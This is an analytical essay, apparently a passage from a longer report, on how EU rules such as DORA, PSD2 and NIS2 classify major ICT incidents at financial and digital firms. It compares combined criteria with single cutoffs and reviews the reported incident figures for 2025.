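AFME represents the firms that would have to report, and the duty it opposes is broader than the EU would need to adopt. A compulsory rule could cover only threats that meet Article 10, which excludes improbable ones. But if AI makes it much easier to find and exploit flaws in old banking systems, many more threats will be both probable and serious, and Article 10 will filter out fewer of them. A weakness of the voluntary rule is that a firm has some reason to leave reporting to others, because it may have to reveal that its own systems are vulnerable while other firms get most of the benefit.

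All three provisions accept something other than measured harm, though the rule on recurring incidents does so only in part, since the incidents must still pass the test together. A break-in or a repeated failure is a sign that a safeguard has failed, which a firm can usually confirm from its own records. Classifying a cyber threat as significant requires a forecast of likely harm, and two careful firms with the same information could disagree about it. Under these provisions, firms must report break-ins and recurring incidents, but reporting significant cyber threats is so far voluntary.

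## Why did the regulators choose a combination of criteria?

DORA's test developed from an older rule for payment firms, which also combined criteria but let one severe effect make an incident major. Supervisors had five years of experience with the payments rule when the ESAs published their draft in 2023. The ESAs tried several combinations on real incidents before choosing one, though their sample seems to have been very small.

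### The payments rule of 2017

From January 2018, the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) required banks and other payment firms to report major incidents. The EBA's *Guidelines on major incident reporting under Directive (EU) 2015/2366 (PSD2)* (2017) set seven criteria, with thresholds at a "lower impact level" and a "higher impact level". An incident was major if it met at least one criterion at the higher level or at least three at the lower level.

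| Criterion | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions affected | More than 10% of the usual number and more than €100,000 | More than 25% of the usual number or more than €5 million |
| Users affected | More than 5,000 and more than 10% of users | More than 50,000 or more than 25% of users |
| Service downtime | More than 2 hours | None |
| Economic impact | None | More than €5 million, or more than the larger of €200,000 and 0.1% of Tier 1 capital (a bank's core capital) |
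| Internal escalation | The firm keeps its chief information officer informed outside routine reports | The same, and the firm is likely to go into crisis mode |
| Other payment firms or shared infrastructure | The incident may spread to them | None |
| Reputational impact | The incident may undermine users' trust | None |

For transactions and users, an incident had to exceed both figures at the lower level but only one of them at the higher level. As a result, at a firm with 4,000 users, no incident could meet the lower threshold for users, but one that affected 1,001 of them met the higher threshold and was major for that reason alone.

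The two levels covered quite different incidents. An incident met three criteria at the lower level if a payment app went down for three hours, the chief information officer received constant updates, and several blogs covered the outage. If a large bank delayed payments worth €6 million for a few minutes, the sum made the incident major, even if hardly anyone noticed.

### What two years of reports showed

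The EBA had to review its guidelines at least every two years. For the first review, it assessed more than 6,000 reports from 2018 and 2019, according to its final report (attached to a circular from Luxembourg's financial supervisor; CSSF, 2021).

About 95% of the reported incidents were operational failures and 5% were security incidents, according to the EBA's *Consultation Paper on the revision of the Guidelines on major incident reporting* (2020). Many of the operational failures, such as temporary glitches and problems with single batches of payments, had barely affected the firm. Yet the thresholds missed some security incidents that the EBA thought supervisors should see, so they caused both overreporting and underreporting.

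The 5% figure is weak evidence of underreporting, since outages may be more common than attacks. Security incidents are still a small minority under DORA, despite its special trigger for break-ins.

The evidence of overreporting is stronger. The EBA considered the €5 million threshold for transactions too low for operational failures. A bank that handles €2.4 billion in payments a day, spread evenly, processes that sum in about three minutes. The EBA proposed to raise the threshold to €15 million, which it expected to remove 30% of the reports that firms had made solely because of that threshold. It also proposed to raise the lower-level amount from €100,000 to €500,000 and to make either the amount or the percentage sufficient. But an operational failure that stopped payments would count towards the lower thresholds for transactions and users only if it lasted more than an hour.

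The EBA did not change how the criteria are combined. It found that about 25% of the reports were based on a single criterion at the higher level, 8% on three or more criteria at the lower level, and 67% on a mix of both levels. The EBA concluded that the guidelines struck a good balance.

These figures can also be read as showing that, in practice, the payments rule worked mostly as a list of alternative single cutoffs. In about 92% of the reports, the incident met at least one criterion at the higher level, which was enough by itself. Only about 8% depended on adding up three milder effects.

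Internal escalation and reputational impact often appeared together in the reports. The EBA suspected that both usually followed from other effects and that firms ticked them to be on the safe side. It also called them "very subjective". When two criteria are often met together, an incident can meet three criteria without having three separate effects.

To catch more security incidents, the EBA proposed an eighth criterion, "breach of security measures". It existed only at the lower level, so a breach still had to meet two other criteria to count as major. According to the CSSF circular, many of the 29 respondents found this wording too broad. A few objected that the criterion concerned an incident's cause, while all the others concerned its impact. The EBA agreed that the wording was too broad, because it could also have covered accidental failures. One remedy was to limit the criterion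 to intentional breaches, but the EBA doubted that firms could tell early on whether a breach was intentional.

The EBA settled on "breach of security of network or information systems", but when it announced the final guidelines, it described this criterion as focusing on malicious actions (EBA, 2021). It estimated that the changes as a whole, which took effect in January 2022, would reduce reportable incidents by more than 10%.

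### The primary and secondary criteria of 2023

The ESAs took a different approach in their consultation paper of June 2023, the ESAs' *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on specifying the criteria for the classification* (2023). They gave each criterion only one level and divided the criteria into two groups:

- **Primary:** clients, financial counterparts and transactions; data losses; critical services affected
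- **Secondary:** reputational impact; duration and service downtime; geographical spread; economic impact

An incident was major if it met two primary criteria, or if it met at least three criteria of which at least one was primary:

```
major (2023 draft) = at least 2 primary criteria
                     OR (at least 3 criteria, including 1 primary)
```

The ESAs chose the primary criteria because the other criteria seemed to complement them or depend on them. Bad press, for example, often follows when many clients lose a service. The ESAs insisted that "secondary" did not mean less important, although a secondary criterion carried less weight in the formula.

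They let two primary criteria suffice mainly because a data breach may meet only the criteria for data losses and critical services.

In the draft, an incident met the criterion for critical services only if the firm had also escalated it to senior management or the board. The ESAs added this condition because experience with the payments rule suggested that a large proportion of incidents would affect some service that counted as critical. The choice was strange, since the EBA had complained three years earlier that escalation was subjective. A bank that informed its board of every outage would have had to report more incidents than a bank that left them to middle managers.

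### All of the criteria, several or one

The ESAs considered whether an incident should have to meet every criterion, several, or just one to be classified as major.

Requiring every criterion would have caught very few incidents. A serious outage that stays within one country can never meet the criterion for geographical spread. In the sample of payment incidents that the ESAs used to compare rules, only 27% met the threshold for economic impact, so requiring all the criteria could have caught at most 27%.

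The ESAs saw a dilemma in classifying an incident as major when it met just one criterion. Loose thresholds would lead firms to send so many reports that supervisors could not concentrate on the incidents that were really major or threatened the wider financial system, while strict thresholds would cause supervisors to miss relevant incidents, especially in certain sectors. For example, a cutoff of €5 million in costs might suit a large bank, but a small crowdfunding platform could go out of business without reaching it.

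Combining criteria eases this dilemma because each threshold can be lower. The ESAs considered thresholds between 5% and 25% for the share of clients affected, and chose 10% partly because this criterion would not make an incident major by itself. Under the payments rule, the share of users affected could be enough by itself, but only above 25%. At a service with 100,000 users, an incident meets the 10% threshold once it affects more than 10,000 people, instead of 25,000.

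The argument is sound but incomplete. The ESAs published no figures for a rule based only on single criteria, and they assumed that such a rule would have to be either loose or strict throughout. The payments rule had mixed the two, so that an incident was major if it met either one strict threshold or a combination of looser ones.

The ESAs faced a smaller version of this dilemma with reputational impact, which DORA lists together with clients, counterparts and transactions. They expected to miss many incidents of interest if the criterion required harm to both the firm's reputation and its clients, but to receive many reports of insignificant incidents if reputational impact carried the same weight as the effect on clients. So they made reputational impact a separate, secondary criterion.

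### Equal weights, two levels and separate rules

The simplest combination would give every criterion equal weight and make an incident major if it met, say, any three. The ESAs rejected this because it ignores how the criteria depend on one another and could classify irrelevant incidents as major. Suppose a bank shares a recruitment website with its branch in another country. The site is down for 30 hours, both offices have to stop hiring and a newspaper mentions it. The incident could meet the criteria for duration, geographical spread and reputation without affecting any clients. Under the draft it would not be major, because none of those criteria was primary.

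Keeping the payments rule's two levels for each criterion was a more serious alternative. The ESAs acknowledged that this rule was good at catching high-impact incidents while filtering out those with only one or two mild effects. But it covered only payment services, and the ESAs doubted they could find two suitable thresholds per criterion for all 20 types of firm. They feared ending up with different thresholds for each sector and a test that would be burdensome for firms to apply.

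The ESAs lost a way to classify an incident as major because of one extreme effect when they dropped the higher level. The hypothetical €5 million currency error is not major under DORA, but under the 2017 payments thresholds its cost alone would have made it major at any bank with less than €5 billion in Tier 1 capital.

The ESAs preferred common thresholds for all sectors because separate ones would have brought back much of the patchwork that DORA was meant to replace. They accepted that an insurer might be down for more than 24 hours without a major incident, while even a short outage could be critical at a stock exchange or a clearing house. They expected the range of criteria to make up for such differences. A credit rating agency, for example, has no transactions to count but can still meet the other criteria.

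For a similar reason, the regulators rejected setting different thresholds for firms of different sizes. A bank, an insurer and an investment firm with the same total assets are not comparable, so there is no obvious way to sort them into small and large. Combining percentages with absolute numbers partly accounts for differences in size.

Under DORA, firms must consider costs in both absolute and relative terms, but the ESAs set only an absolute threshold for economic impact, €100,000, because they could not find a common denominator for a relative one. Many types of firm do not report Tier 1 capital, and revenue, profit and assets mean different things in different business models. The payments rule had used Tier 1 capital, but firms had almost never relied on its cost criterion, which the industry found too complex. The ESAs expected that small firms would seldom reach €100,000, and this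 was their main concession to proportionality for this criterion.

### Four rules and one sample

To compare combinations of criteria, the ESAs applied them to a "carefully selected" sample of payment incidents that firms had reported as major. Most were prominent incidents that should count as major under DORA. The rest were less prominent ones that supervisors might regard as overreporting. A good combination would classify all of the prominent incidents as major, and few of the others.

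The consultation paper presented three scenarios, and the ESAs' final report of January 2024 added the rule that now applies.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Two criteria, at least one of them primary | Two criteria, at least one of them primary, with narrower definitions | Two primary criteria, or three criteria including one primary | Critical services, plus either two other criteria or malicious access |
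| All incidents caught | 93% | 67% | 87% | 87% |
| Prominent incidents caught | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Less prominent incidents caught | 80% | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Outcome | Rejected | Rejected | Proposed in 2023 | Adopted |

In scenarios 1 and 2, a loss of the authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data was also enough by itself.

Scenario 2 separated the two groups of payment incidents perfectly. It required the same number of criteria as scenario 1, so the improvement came entirely from how the ESAs defined them. In scenario 1, escalation to senior management counted as reputational impact, and 80% of the sample met that criterion. Scenario 2 made escalation a condition for the critical-services criterion instead. The share meeting the reputational criterion fell to 40%, and the share meeting the critical-services criterion fell from 93% to 73%. Scenario 1 also treated downtime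 and unavailable data as separate criteria, so an outage could meet both. Scenario 2 combined them into one.

The ESAs dropped scenario 2 because it worked poorly outside the payments sector. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), one of the ESAs, tested the scenarios on incidents at the firms it supervises. Scenario 1 caught all of the incidents, while scenario 2 caught significantly fewer and missed some prominent ones. The ESAs thought scenario 2 would probably perform just as poorly at other firms in the investment sector.

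Scenario 3 caught every prominent incident in both sectors. The ESAs called it a good compromise but conceded that it was still "slightly on the overreporting side" for payments. They could have avoided the overreporting by using scenario 2 for payment firms and another rule for investment firms, but they had already decided against separate rules. In effect, payment firms have to send some unnecessary reports so that one test can apply to the whole financial sector.

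### From the draft to the present rule

The ESAs received 105 responses to the consultation and published their final draft in January 2024. The draft replaced the primary and secondary criteria with the current critical-services condition and six further criteria. Those six have equal weight, an approach the ESAs had rejected the previous June. The critical-services condition now excludes incidents like the failure of the recruitment website.

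For incidents without a break-in, the final rule is harder to meet than the draft. Suppose a 90-minute outage affects critical services and 15% of a bank's clients, and the bank escalates it to its board. The outage would have been major under the draft because it meets two primary criteria. It is not major under the final rule, because it meets the critical-services condition but only one of the two further thresholds required. Under the draft, an incident could also be major without affecting critical services, for example if it harmed both a large share of clients and important data.

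The ESAs also raised some thresholds, including the one for the number of clients, which went from 50,000 to 100,000. However, they dropped the escalation condition from the test for whether an incident affects critical services. The test no longer depends on a firm's escalation habits, but it is now much easier to meet and excludes few incidents.

Break-ins, by contrast, gained weight over time. The 2017 payments rule had no criterion for them. From 2022, a security breach counted toward the three lower-level criteria an incident needed to be classified as major. The final DORA rule made malicious access a standalone trigger.

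### How much the scenario test proves

The ESAs did not state how many payment incidents they tested, but the percentages strongly suggest 15. Every share reported for the whole sample matches a whole number of incidents out of 15: 93% is 14, 87% is 13, 67% is 10 and 27% is 4. Scenario 2 caught all of the prominent incidents and none of the others, or 67% overall, so the sample probably consisted of 10 prominent and 5 less prominent incidents. A larger multiple of 15 would also fit, but it would be quite a coincidence if every share still matched a whole number out of 15.

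If the inference is right, the difference between 80% and 60% is a single incident. The consultation paper gave 80% for scenario 3, but that does not fit its overall figure of 87%, because four of the less prominent incidents and all ten prominent ones would make 93%. The final report's figure of 60% does fit.

All four rules caught all ten prominent incidents in the payment sample, so only the five less prominent ones could show a difference between the rules. Catching all ten is also not strong evidence that a rule is reliable. A rule that misses one prominent incident in five on average would still catch all ten in about 11% of random samples, and this sample was not random.

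A more basic problem is that the sample contained no minor incidents. The ESAs acknowledged that neither they nor national authorities had information about them, because firms had reported only the major ones. Even the less prominent incidents in the sample had passed the payments test, so they were a poor substitute for minor ones. The ESAs could therefore see whether a new rule would remove some unnecessary reports, but could not measure how many it would add.

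That number could be large even if the rule rarely makes a mistake. Suppose there are 100 minor incidents for every prominent one. A rule that catches every prominent incident and wrongly catches 2% of the minor ones would produce two unnecessary reports for each useful one. It would still get a perfect score on the scenario test, which doesn't count false alarms.

The ESAs tried to address this indirectly. Fewer incidents in the sample met the critical-services criterion in scenario 3 than in scenario 1, so they expected scenario 3 to bring in fewer incidents that firms had not previously reported. That argument was reasonable for the draft, but it does not apply to the test firms now use, because the difference came from the escalation condition, which the final rule omits.

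The sample also included only incidents that were major under the payments rule, so it could not show what that rule had missed. Only 13% of the sample, probably two incidents, involved a loss of the authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data. That is very little evidence of how a rule handles security incidents, which the EBA was most worried were being underreported.

The published evidence for other sectors is even thinner. The ESAs described the results from ESMA and some national authorities without giving percentages, and reported no separate results for insurers or pension institutions. The test does support the decision to drop scenario 2, because missing even a few prominent incidents is a good reason to doubt a rule. It gives much less reason to prefer the final rule to the 2023 draft, since both scored the same on the payment sample.

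Firms now hold the missing data, because their records under DORA include minor incidents. Supervisors could draw a random sample from those records and count how many incidents the test wrongly classifies as major.

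## What does a combination catch that a single cutoff misses, and the reverse?

A combined test is good at catching incidents that do moderate harm in several ways, while a single cutoff is good at catching extreme harm of one kind. How well a combined test works depends on how many criteria it requires and how much they overlap.

### The arithmetic of "at least two of six"

Suppose that 10% of incidents meet each of six criteria, and that the criteria are independent, so meeting one makes an incident no more likely to meet another. The share of incidents that meet at least *k* of *n* criteria is then:

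```
share = sum of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), for j from k to n
```

Here *p* is the share of incidents that meet each criterion (0.1), and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* criteria from *n*. A rule that requires at least one of the six criteria catches 46.9% of incidents. Requiring at least two catches 11.4%, and requiring all six catches one in a million.

These figures show how many reports a rule produces, but not how well it separates serious incidents from minor ones. To estimate that, suppose the 10% applies only to minor incidents and a serious incident has a 60% chance of meeting each criterion.

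| Rule | Serious incidents caught | Minor incidents caught |
|---|---|---|
| One particular criterion | 60% | 10% |
| Any one of six | 99.6% | 46.9% |
| Any two of six | 95.9% | 11.4% |
| Any three of six | 82.1% | 1.6% |
| All six | 4.7% | 0.0001% |

A single cutoff and the two-of-six rule flag almost the same share of minor incidents, but the single cutoff misses 40% of the serious ones and the two-of-six rule only 4%. This is because a serious incident that stays below one threshold will probably exceed two others, while a minor incident rarely exceeds two by chance.

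Requiring two criteria is not necessarily best. If there are 100 minor incidents for every serious one, the two-of-six rule produces about 12 unnecessary reports for each useful one. The three-of-six rule produces about two, but misses 18% of the serious incidents.

The percentages are invented, and the combination does well partly because each criterion is a mediocre guide by itself. If nearly all serious incidents and hardly any minor ones met one criterion, a cutoff on that criterion would be hard to improve on. The ESAs had no such criterion for financial firms. They noted in their *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards* that some criteria, such as geographical spread, could not work alone.

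### When one event counts twice

DORA's criteria are not independent. Suppose that two of the six always occur together. The 10% of minor incidents that meet this pair then qualify automatically, and a few others qualify by meeting two of the remaining four criteria. The two-of-six rule then catches 14.7% of minor incidents, compared with 11.4% if all six were independent.

When criteria overlap, the rule also catches fewer serious incidents, 92.8% instead of 95.9%, because it has only five separate signs to use. Overlap can therefore increase both overreporting and underreporting.

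The sample of payment incidents that the ESAs used to compare rules shows signs of such an overlap. When they treated downtime and unavailable data as separate criteria, 67% of the incidents met each one. These were probably mostly the same incidents, since customers who cannot log in to their bank cannot see their data either. When the ESAs counted unavailable data as a data loss, the share of incidents meeting the data loss criterion rose from 13% to 73%.

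The final rule still counts unavailable data separately from downtime, but it limits the double counting by including a data loss only if it harms the firm's business or compliance.

The European Association of Co-operative Banks (EACB) had raised a similar problem with the older payments rule, under which three milder effects made an incident major. Its *Response to consultation paper on the draft revised Guidelines* warned that a security breach could also lead to internal escalation and count as reputational harm. A bank would then have to report an incident that met three criteria but had no immediate effect on users or services.

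The ESAs found a strong correlation between the number of clients affected and downtime, the two criteria behind most major incidents in 2025. Both may reflect how serious the fault is, since a fault in a bank's central systems tends to affect more clients and take longer to repair than a fault in a minor feature. The correlation therefore does not prove that the test counts the same harm twice. In the example with 60% and 10%, the criteria are also correlated across all incidents, simply because serious incidents meet more of them.

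For complete outages, though, the client and duration thresholds do overlap. An app that fails completely locks out all of its users, so it meets the client threshold immediately and the outage becomes major soon after the two-hour mark. In effect, DORA classifies complete outages by duration alone. The client threshold matters more for partial failures, which can last all day and affect only 1% of clients.

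Supervisors could distinguish between the two explanations by checking whether the criteria still occur together among minor incidents. If they do, the second threshold adds little evidence.

### Counting thresholds and adding up scores

Decision theory distinguishes compensatory rules, which let a high score on one criterion make up for low scores on others, from noncompensatory rules, which do not. If a university averages a student's marks on six exams, it is using a compensatory rule, because a high mark in history can offset a poor one in physics. Requiring students to pass at least four of the six exams is noncompensatory, because a high pass counts the same as a narrow one.

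DORA's test is noncompensatory. Denis Bouyssou and Thierry Marchant studied such rules for multiple-criteria decision-making (MCDM) in *An axiomatic approach to noncompensatory sorting methods in MCDM* (2007). In their model, each case either meets or fails each criterion, and the rule lists which sets of criteria are sufficient. Adding a criterion to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. The 16 minimal routes to a major incident are the smallest sufficient sets in DORA's test.

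The European Commission wanted some criteria to have "more prominence" than others. A compensatory rule would give those criteria larger weights. Under DORA, an incident must instead meet the critical-services condition to count as major, however much harm it causes under the other criteria.

The most common compensatory rule is a weighted sum. A simple version for DORA would divide each measurement by its threshold and add up the results. Suppose that two outages at a bank meet no thresholds other than those in this table:

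| | Outage A | Outage B |
|---|---|---|
| Clients affected | 9.9% | 1% |
| Downtime | 1 hour 55 minutes | 2 hours 1 minute |
| Costs | €99,000 | €100,001 |
| Thresholds met | 0 | 2 |
| Sum of the three ratios | 2.94 | 2.11 |

Under DORA, outage B is major and outage A is not, although A affected nearly ten times as many clients and was almost as long and as expensive. A weighted sum with a cutoff of 2.5 would reverse both results and also catch the €5 million currency error.

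Adding the ratios in a weighted sum treats two hours of downtime, €100,000 in costs and 10% of clients as equally bad, and a regulator would probably struggle to justify that equivalence for banks, insurers and stock exchanges alike. Media coverage and cross-border effects are yes-or-no criteria in DORA, so they would need made-up scores. A badly wrong cost estimate could also outweigh everything else, whereas under DORA it counts as one threshold at most.

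### What the higher level added

There is an intermediate solution, which is to give a criterion more than one threshold. Suppose that supervisors make the following judgements about incidents that affect critical services and have no other notable effects:

- An incident that costs €150,000 is not major.
- An outage of three hours that costs almost nothing is not major.
- An outage of three hours that costs €150,000 is major.
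- An incident that costs €5 million is major.

No rule with one threshold for cost can reproduce all four judgements. A cost of €150,000 affects the judgement about the outage, so the threshold has to be below that. But then the rule has to treat €150,000 and €5 million alike. Bouyssou and Marchant's model requires, in essence, that only two levels of each criterion matter, and here three levels of cost matter.

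The payments rule could handle such cases because it had a "higher impact level", at which one criterion was enough. It made no distinction beyond that level, so a loss of €600 million counted the same as one of €6 million. The higher level ended on 17 January 2025, when the EBA's *Guidelines on major incidents reporting under PSD2* ceased to apply.

Banks had complained that the higher level caught trivial incidents. In its *Response to consultation paper on the draft revised Guidelines*, the European Banking Federation (EBF) argued that a large bank could exceed the transaction threshold even when downtime was limited. It suggested a threshold of €25 million for such banks, instead of the €15 million that the EBA had proposed. At a bank that processes €2.4 billion a day, evenly spread, an outage would then have reached the threshold after 15 minutes instead of 9.

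The EACB wanted a minimum duration of one hour at the higher level as well. It pointed out that a one-second outage of an online banking system probably affects 100% of its users, but nobody would call it a major incident.

Both associations represent banks that would have had fewer reports to write, but the objection about the one-second outage is a good one. The share of users affected means little unless the rule also considers how long they were affected. The EACB's remedy would have replaced a single cutoff with a combination of two measurements.

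### A law that requires only one criterion

The EU has taken the opposite approach for cloud companies, online marketplaces and other digital businesses, which are subject to its general cybersecurity directive, NIS2. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024), an incident at one of these companies is "significant", and therefore reportable, if it meets any one of a list of criteria. Those that apply to every company include:

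- a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of the previous year's turnover, whichever is lower
- the theft of the company's trade secrets
- a person's death or considerable damage to a person's health
- successful and unauthorised access to its systems that appears malicious and could cause severe operational disruption

The criteria for losses, stolen secrets, deaths and damage to health also cover incidents that *could* have caused these harms. An outage that might have cut off an emergency service could therefore qualify even if nobody was hurt.

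Other criteria depend on the type of company. These are the ones for outages:

| Type of company | Service completely unavailable | Service slow or partly unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name (DNS) services, which translate web addresses into numerical ones | More than 30 minutes | Average response time above 10 seconds for more than an hour |
| Registries for top-level domains such as .eu | Any length of time | Average response time above 10 seconds for more than an hour |
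| Cloud services, content delivery networks and managed IT services | More than 30 minutes | More than 5% of EU users or 1 million of them, whichever is smaller, for more than an hour |
| Data centres | Any length of time | More than an hour |
| Online marketplaces, search engines and social networks | Any length of time, for more than 5% of EU users or 1 million of them, whichever is smaller | Any length of time, for the same number of users |

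Any compromise of data related to a cloud company's service is significant if it appears malicious. If it appears accidental, it is significant only if it affects more than 5% of the service's EU users or more than 1 million of them.

Suppose a service fails completely for 40 minutes at night, with few complaints and little cost. At a cloud company, the failure is significant because it lasted more than 30 minutes. At a bank, it is not major because it meets only the threshold for clients.

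Suppose a fault makes a service partly unavailable for three hours, affects 3% of its 2 million users and costs €150,000. At a bank, this is a major incident because it exceeds the thresholds for downtime and cost. At a cloud company with a turnover of €50 million, it is not significant because the cost and the number of affected users are both too low.

These results depend on the thresholds as well as on whether one criterion or two are required. The cost thresholds fit the ESAs' argument that a combination allows each threshold to be lower, since DORA's €100,000 is below the NIS2 threshold for any company with a turnover of more than €2 million. The user thresholds fit less well because NIS2 uses 5% where DORA uses 10%, although NIS2's absolute number is ten times DORA's.

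Under NIS2, any one criterion is enough, but a single criterion can also combine conditions. When a cloud service is partly unavailable, the European Commission requires both a minimum number of users and a minimum duration, much as the EACB had wanted for payments.

Both laws accept a single trigger for break-ins. Under DORA, access that may result in data losses is enough. Under NIS2, the access must be such that it could severely disrupt operations, for example because an intruder has prepared for a later attack. But NIS2 requires only that the access is *suspected* to be malicious, which helps when a firm cannot yet tell whether a breach was intentional.

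### Clarity and the need for data

A single cutoff is the easiest rule to explain and requires only one measurement. A list of alternative criteria is almost as clear, because a company can read each one separately, but the criteria may have to differ between sectors. The Commission needed ten articles of the NIS2 regulation to set criteria for particular types of company. DORA applies one set of six thresholds to 20 types of firm, but its formula is more complicated.

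Under DORA and NIS2, a firm needs less data to conclude that an incident is reportable than to conclude that it is not. Under DORA, a firm that has established an effect on critical services can classify the incident as major as soon as it knows that two thresholds have been met. To conclude that the incident is not major, it must rule out a qualifying break-in and at least five of the six thresholds. Under NIS2, one criterion is enough to make an incident significant, but a firm must rule out all of them before deciding not to report. A weighted sum would usually require a figure for every criterion.

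Both laws reduce this burden by allowing estimates. Under NIS2, a company that cannot count the affected users uses the highest number the incident could have affected, which makes reporting more likely. It does not have to collect health information it has no access to.

### Gaming and errors near a threshold

A firm that wants to avoid reporting can look for the figure that is easiest to adjust. In the example where the criteria are independent and 10% of incidents meet each one, 86% of the incidents caught by the two-of-six rule meet exactly two thresholds. To avoid reporting one of these, the firm has to bring only one criterion below its threshold, and it can choose the vaguer one. If an incident qualifies through downtime and reputation, the firm has little room to dispute the downtime but a good deal of room to dispute whether the complaints were "repetitive".

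If meeting any one criterion makes an incident reportable, a firm that wants to avoid reporting has to keep every figure below its threshold. That is harder when an incident meets several criteria, but 76% of the incidents caught in the same example meet only one. A firm may also be able to avoid reporting through how it describes an incident. A cloud company whose service has been down for 45 minutes must report a complete outage but may not have to report a partial one, so it has a reason to point to any feature that still worked.

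Vague criteria can also lead to too many reports. The EACB observed that almost every incident has *some* effect on a firm's reputation, so a yes-or-no question encourages firms to answer yes even when the effect is small.

Honest mistakes also matter, because under all of these rules a tiny difference can change the result. Under the two-of-six rule, a mistake about whether an incident meets one criterion changes the result only if the incident meets exactly one of the other five, which is true of 33% of incidents in the same example. If any one criterion is enough, the mistake changes the result only if the incident meets none of the other five, which is true of 59%. With a single cutoff, a mistake about whether the incident meets it always changes the result.

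However, a firm that assesses six criteria has six chances to make a mistake. If it misjudges each criterion 2% of the time, it will misclassify about 2% of incidents under a single cutoff, 4% under the two-of-six rule and 7% if any one criterion is enough. The single cutoff leads to the fewest mistakes in applying the rule, but it can still miss serious incidents when every measurement is correct. In the example with serious and minor incidents, it missed 40% of the serious ones this way.

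## What has the rule caught since 2025?

Firms reported 3,383 major incidents for 2025, the first year DORA applied. Most occurred at banks, and more than half affected fewer than 1,000 clients or none. The European Supervisory Authorities published these figures on 3 June 2026 in the first of the annual reviews DORA requires.

### What the figures cover

The ESAs counted only incidents that occurred in 2025 and whose final report the firm had submitted by 5 February 2026. They waited until February to include more December incidents, and left out open cases because a firm might still reclassify them as non-major.

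This excluded about 15% of the major incidents that firms had notified, so the full number was probably close to 4,000. The excluded incidents are probably not typical, because a firm sends its final report after it has found the root cause, and that usually takes longer for a break-in or a complicated failure than for a faulty update. The figures may therefore understate how many incidents were complex or malicious.

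The 3,383 incidents amount to 0.18 per firm, or about one for every five or six firms.

| | Major incidents in 2025 |
|---|---|
| At banks | More than 60% (0.57 per bank) |
| At payment and e-money firms | 16% (0.23 per firm) |
| With cross-border effects | 1,056, or 31% |
| Type: system failure | 51% |
| Type: external event | 27% |
| Type: payment-related | 18% |
| Type: cybersecurity | 10% |
| Due to a failure at a third party | 29% |

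The types overlap because a firm can choose more than one for the same incident.

Banks reported more than twice as many incidents per firm as payment firms. The ESAs warn against treating this as a sign of weakness and point to banks' earlier experience with reporting, their heavily used digital services, and the IT systems that many small banks share. Pillsbury, a law firm, concludes that a high count may reflect how well a firm detects and reports incidents more than how fragile its systems are. That could explain why banks reported more than firms that were new to reporting, but not why they reported more than payment firms, since both have had to report major incidents since 2018. Shared IT systems seem a better explanation for that gap.

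### One event, many reports

Suppose an IT company runs the account systems of 60 savings banks, and those systems fail for three hours on a weekday. Each bank loses a critical service and exceeds the thresholds for clients and downtime, so one failure produces 60 major incidents. Under certain conditions, the IT company may send a single combined report on behalf of all the banks.

The total of 3,383 is therefore the number of times an incident was major for a firm. The number of separate failures must be lower, possibly much lower, but the ESAs do not give it. Failures at third parties caused about 980 of the incidents. If those failures had hit an average of ten firms each, there would have been only about 98 of them.

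Reports peaked in February, April and May 2025. The ESAs attribute the February peak to a payment system outage, the April peak to a power cut, and the May peak to two events that they do not describe.

The outage began on 27 February at TARGET, the payment infrastructure of the Eurosystem (the European Central Bank and the euro area's national central banks). A storage component failed in a way that nobody had seen before in similar systems. T2, which settles large payments between banks, was unavailable for about 10 hours, and T2S, which settles securities trades, for about 8 hours. The instant payment system partly failed for about an hour. The Eurosystem switched to its backup site and checked the data before restarting. In some places, salaries and pensions arrived late.

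Central banks are not among DORA's 20 types of financial entity, so the reports came from firms that depended on TARGET. A bank whose payments were stuck for most of the day had lost a critical service, had more than two hours of downtime and had probably missed over 10% of its daily transactions by value. The incident was major for that bank even if its own systems worked normally.

The blackout of 28 April is a harder case for the rule. Spain's electricity grid failed at 12:30, and the power cut, which also hit Portugal, lasted about 10 hours. The data centres of major banks and insurers kept running on generators. But many branches had no power or connection, card terminals stopped working, and many customers could not reach working banking apps because they had no internet access.

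Whether such an app was "down" is debatable. Under the Classification Regulation, downtime starts when a service becomes fully or partly unavailable to clients, which suggests that it was. But the fault lay in the telephone and internet networks, and the ESAs write that online services "continued to operate normally". If two banks had identical apps, one could reasonably have recorded ten hours of downtime and the other none.

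When many firms report the same event, their reports help supervisors see which firms depend on the same system. But they also make the yearly total a poor measure of how often firms fail. The total could fall in a year without a large shared outage even if no firm had improved.

### Which thresholds incidents met, and how much harm they did

Most incidents qualified as major mainly through two criteria, one for duration and downtime and the other for clients, counterparts and transactions. Reputational impact contributed in about 16% of cases. Most of the 1,056 cross-border incidents should also have met the threshold for geographical spread. About 8% of all major incidents, or roughly 270, affected more than ten countries.

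Most of the incidents did little measurable harm:

| Effect | Share of major incidents |
|---|---|
| No clients affected, or fewer than 1,000 | Almost 60% |
| No transactions affected | 32% |
| Fewer than 1,000 transactions affected | 26% |
| More than 1 million transactions affected | 1% (30 incidents) |
| Financial counterparts affected | Less than 18% |
| No costs reported | Almost 40% |
| Costs below €1,000 | About 10% |
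| Cost field left blank | 15% |

The ESAs conclude that two thirds of the incidents caused little or no disruption to clients and transactions. This slightly overstates their own figures, since the two lowest categories for transactions add up to 58%.

Incidents that affect so few clients can still be major, because they can also meet the client threshold as a percentage, and a break-in can count as major without affecting any clients.

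### Errors in the reports

The cost figures are probably the least reliable. The European Supervisory Authorities suspect that some firms reported no costs because they had left out the pay of staff who dealt with the incident. Official guidance requires firms to count working time "clearly allocated to the handling of the incident", even for staff already assigned to handling incidents. If eight salaried engineers at a bank each spend five hours on an outage, at €60 an hour, the bank should report €2,400 instead of zero.

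Firms also had to state how much money they had recovered, for example from insurers. About a third gave answers that the ESAs could not compare, and some entered a date instead of an amount.

Other errors affected the number of incidents. One firm applied the classification criteria differently from other firms for a long period in 2025, which raised the total for its sector (trade repositories and other firms that collect and report market data). The ESAs do not name the firm or explain what it did differently.

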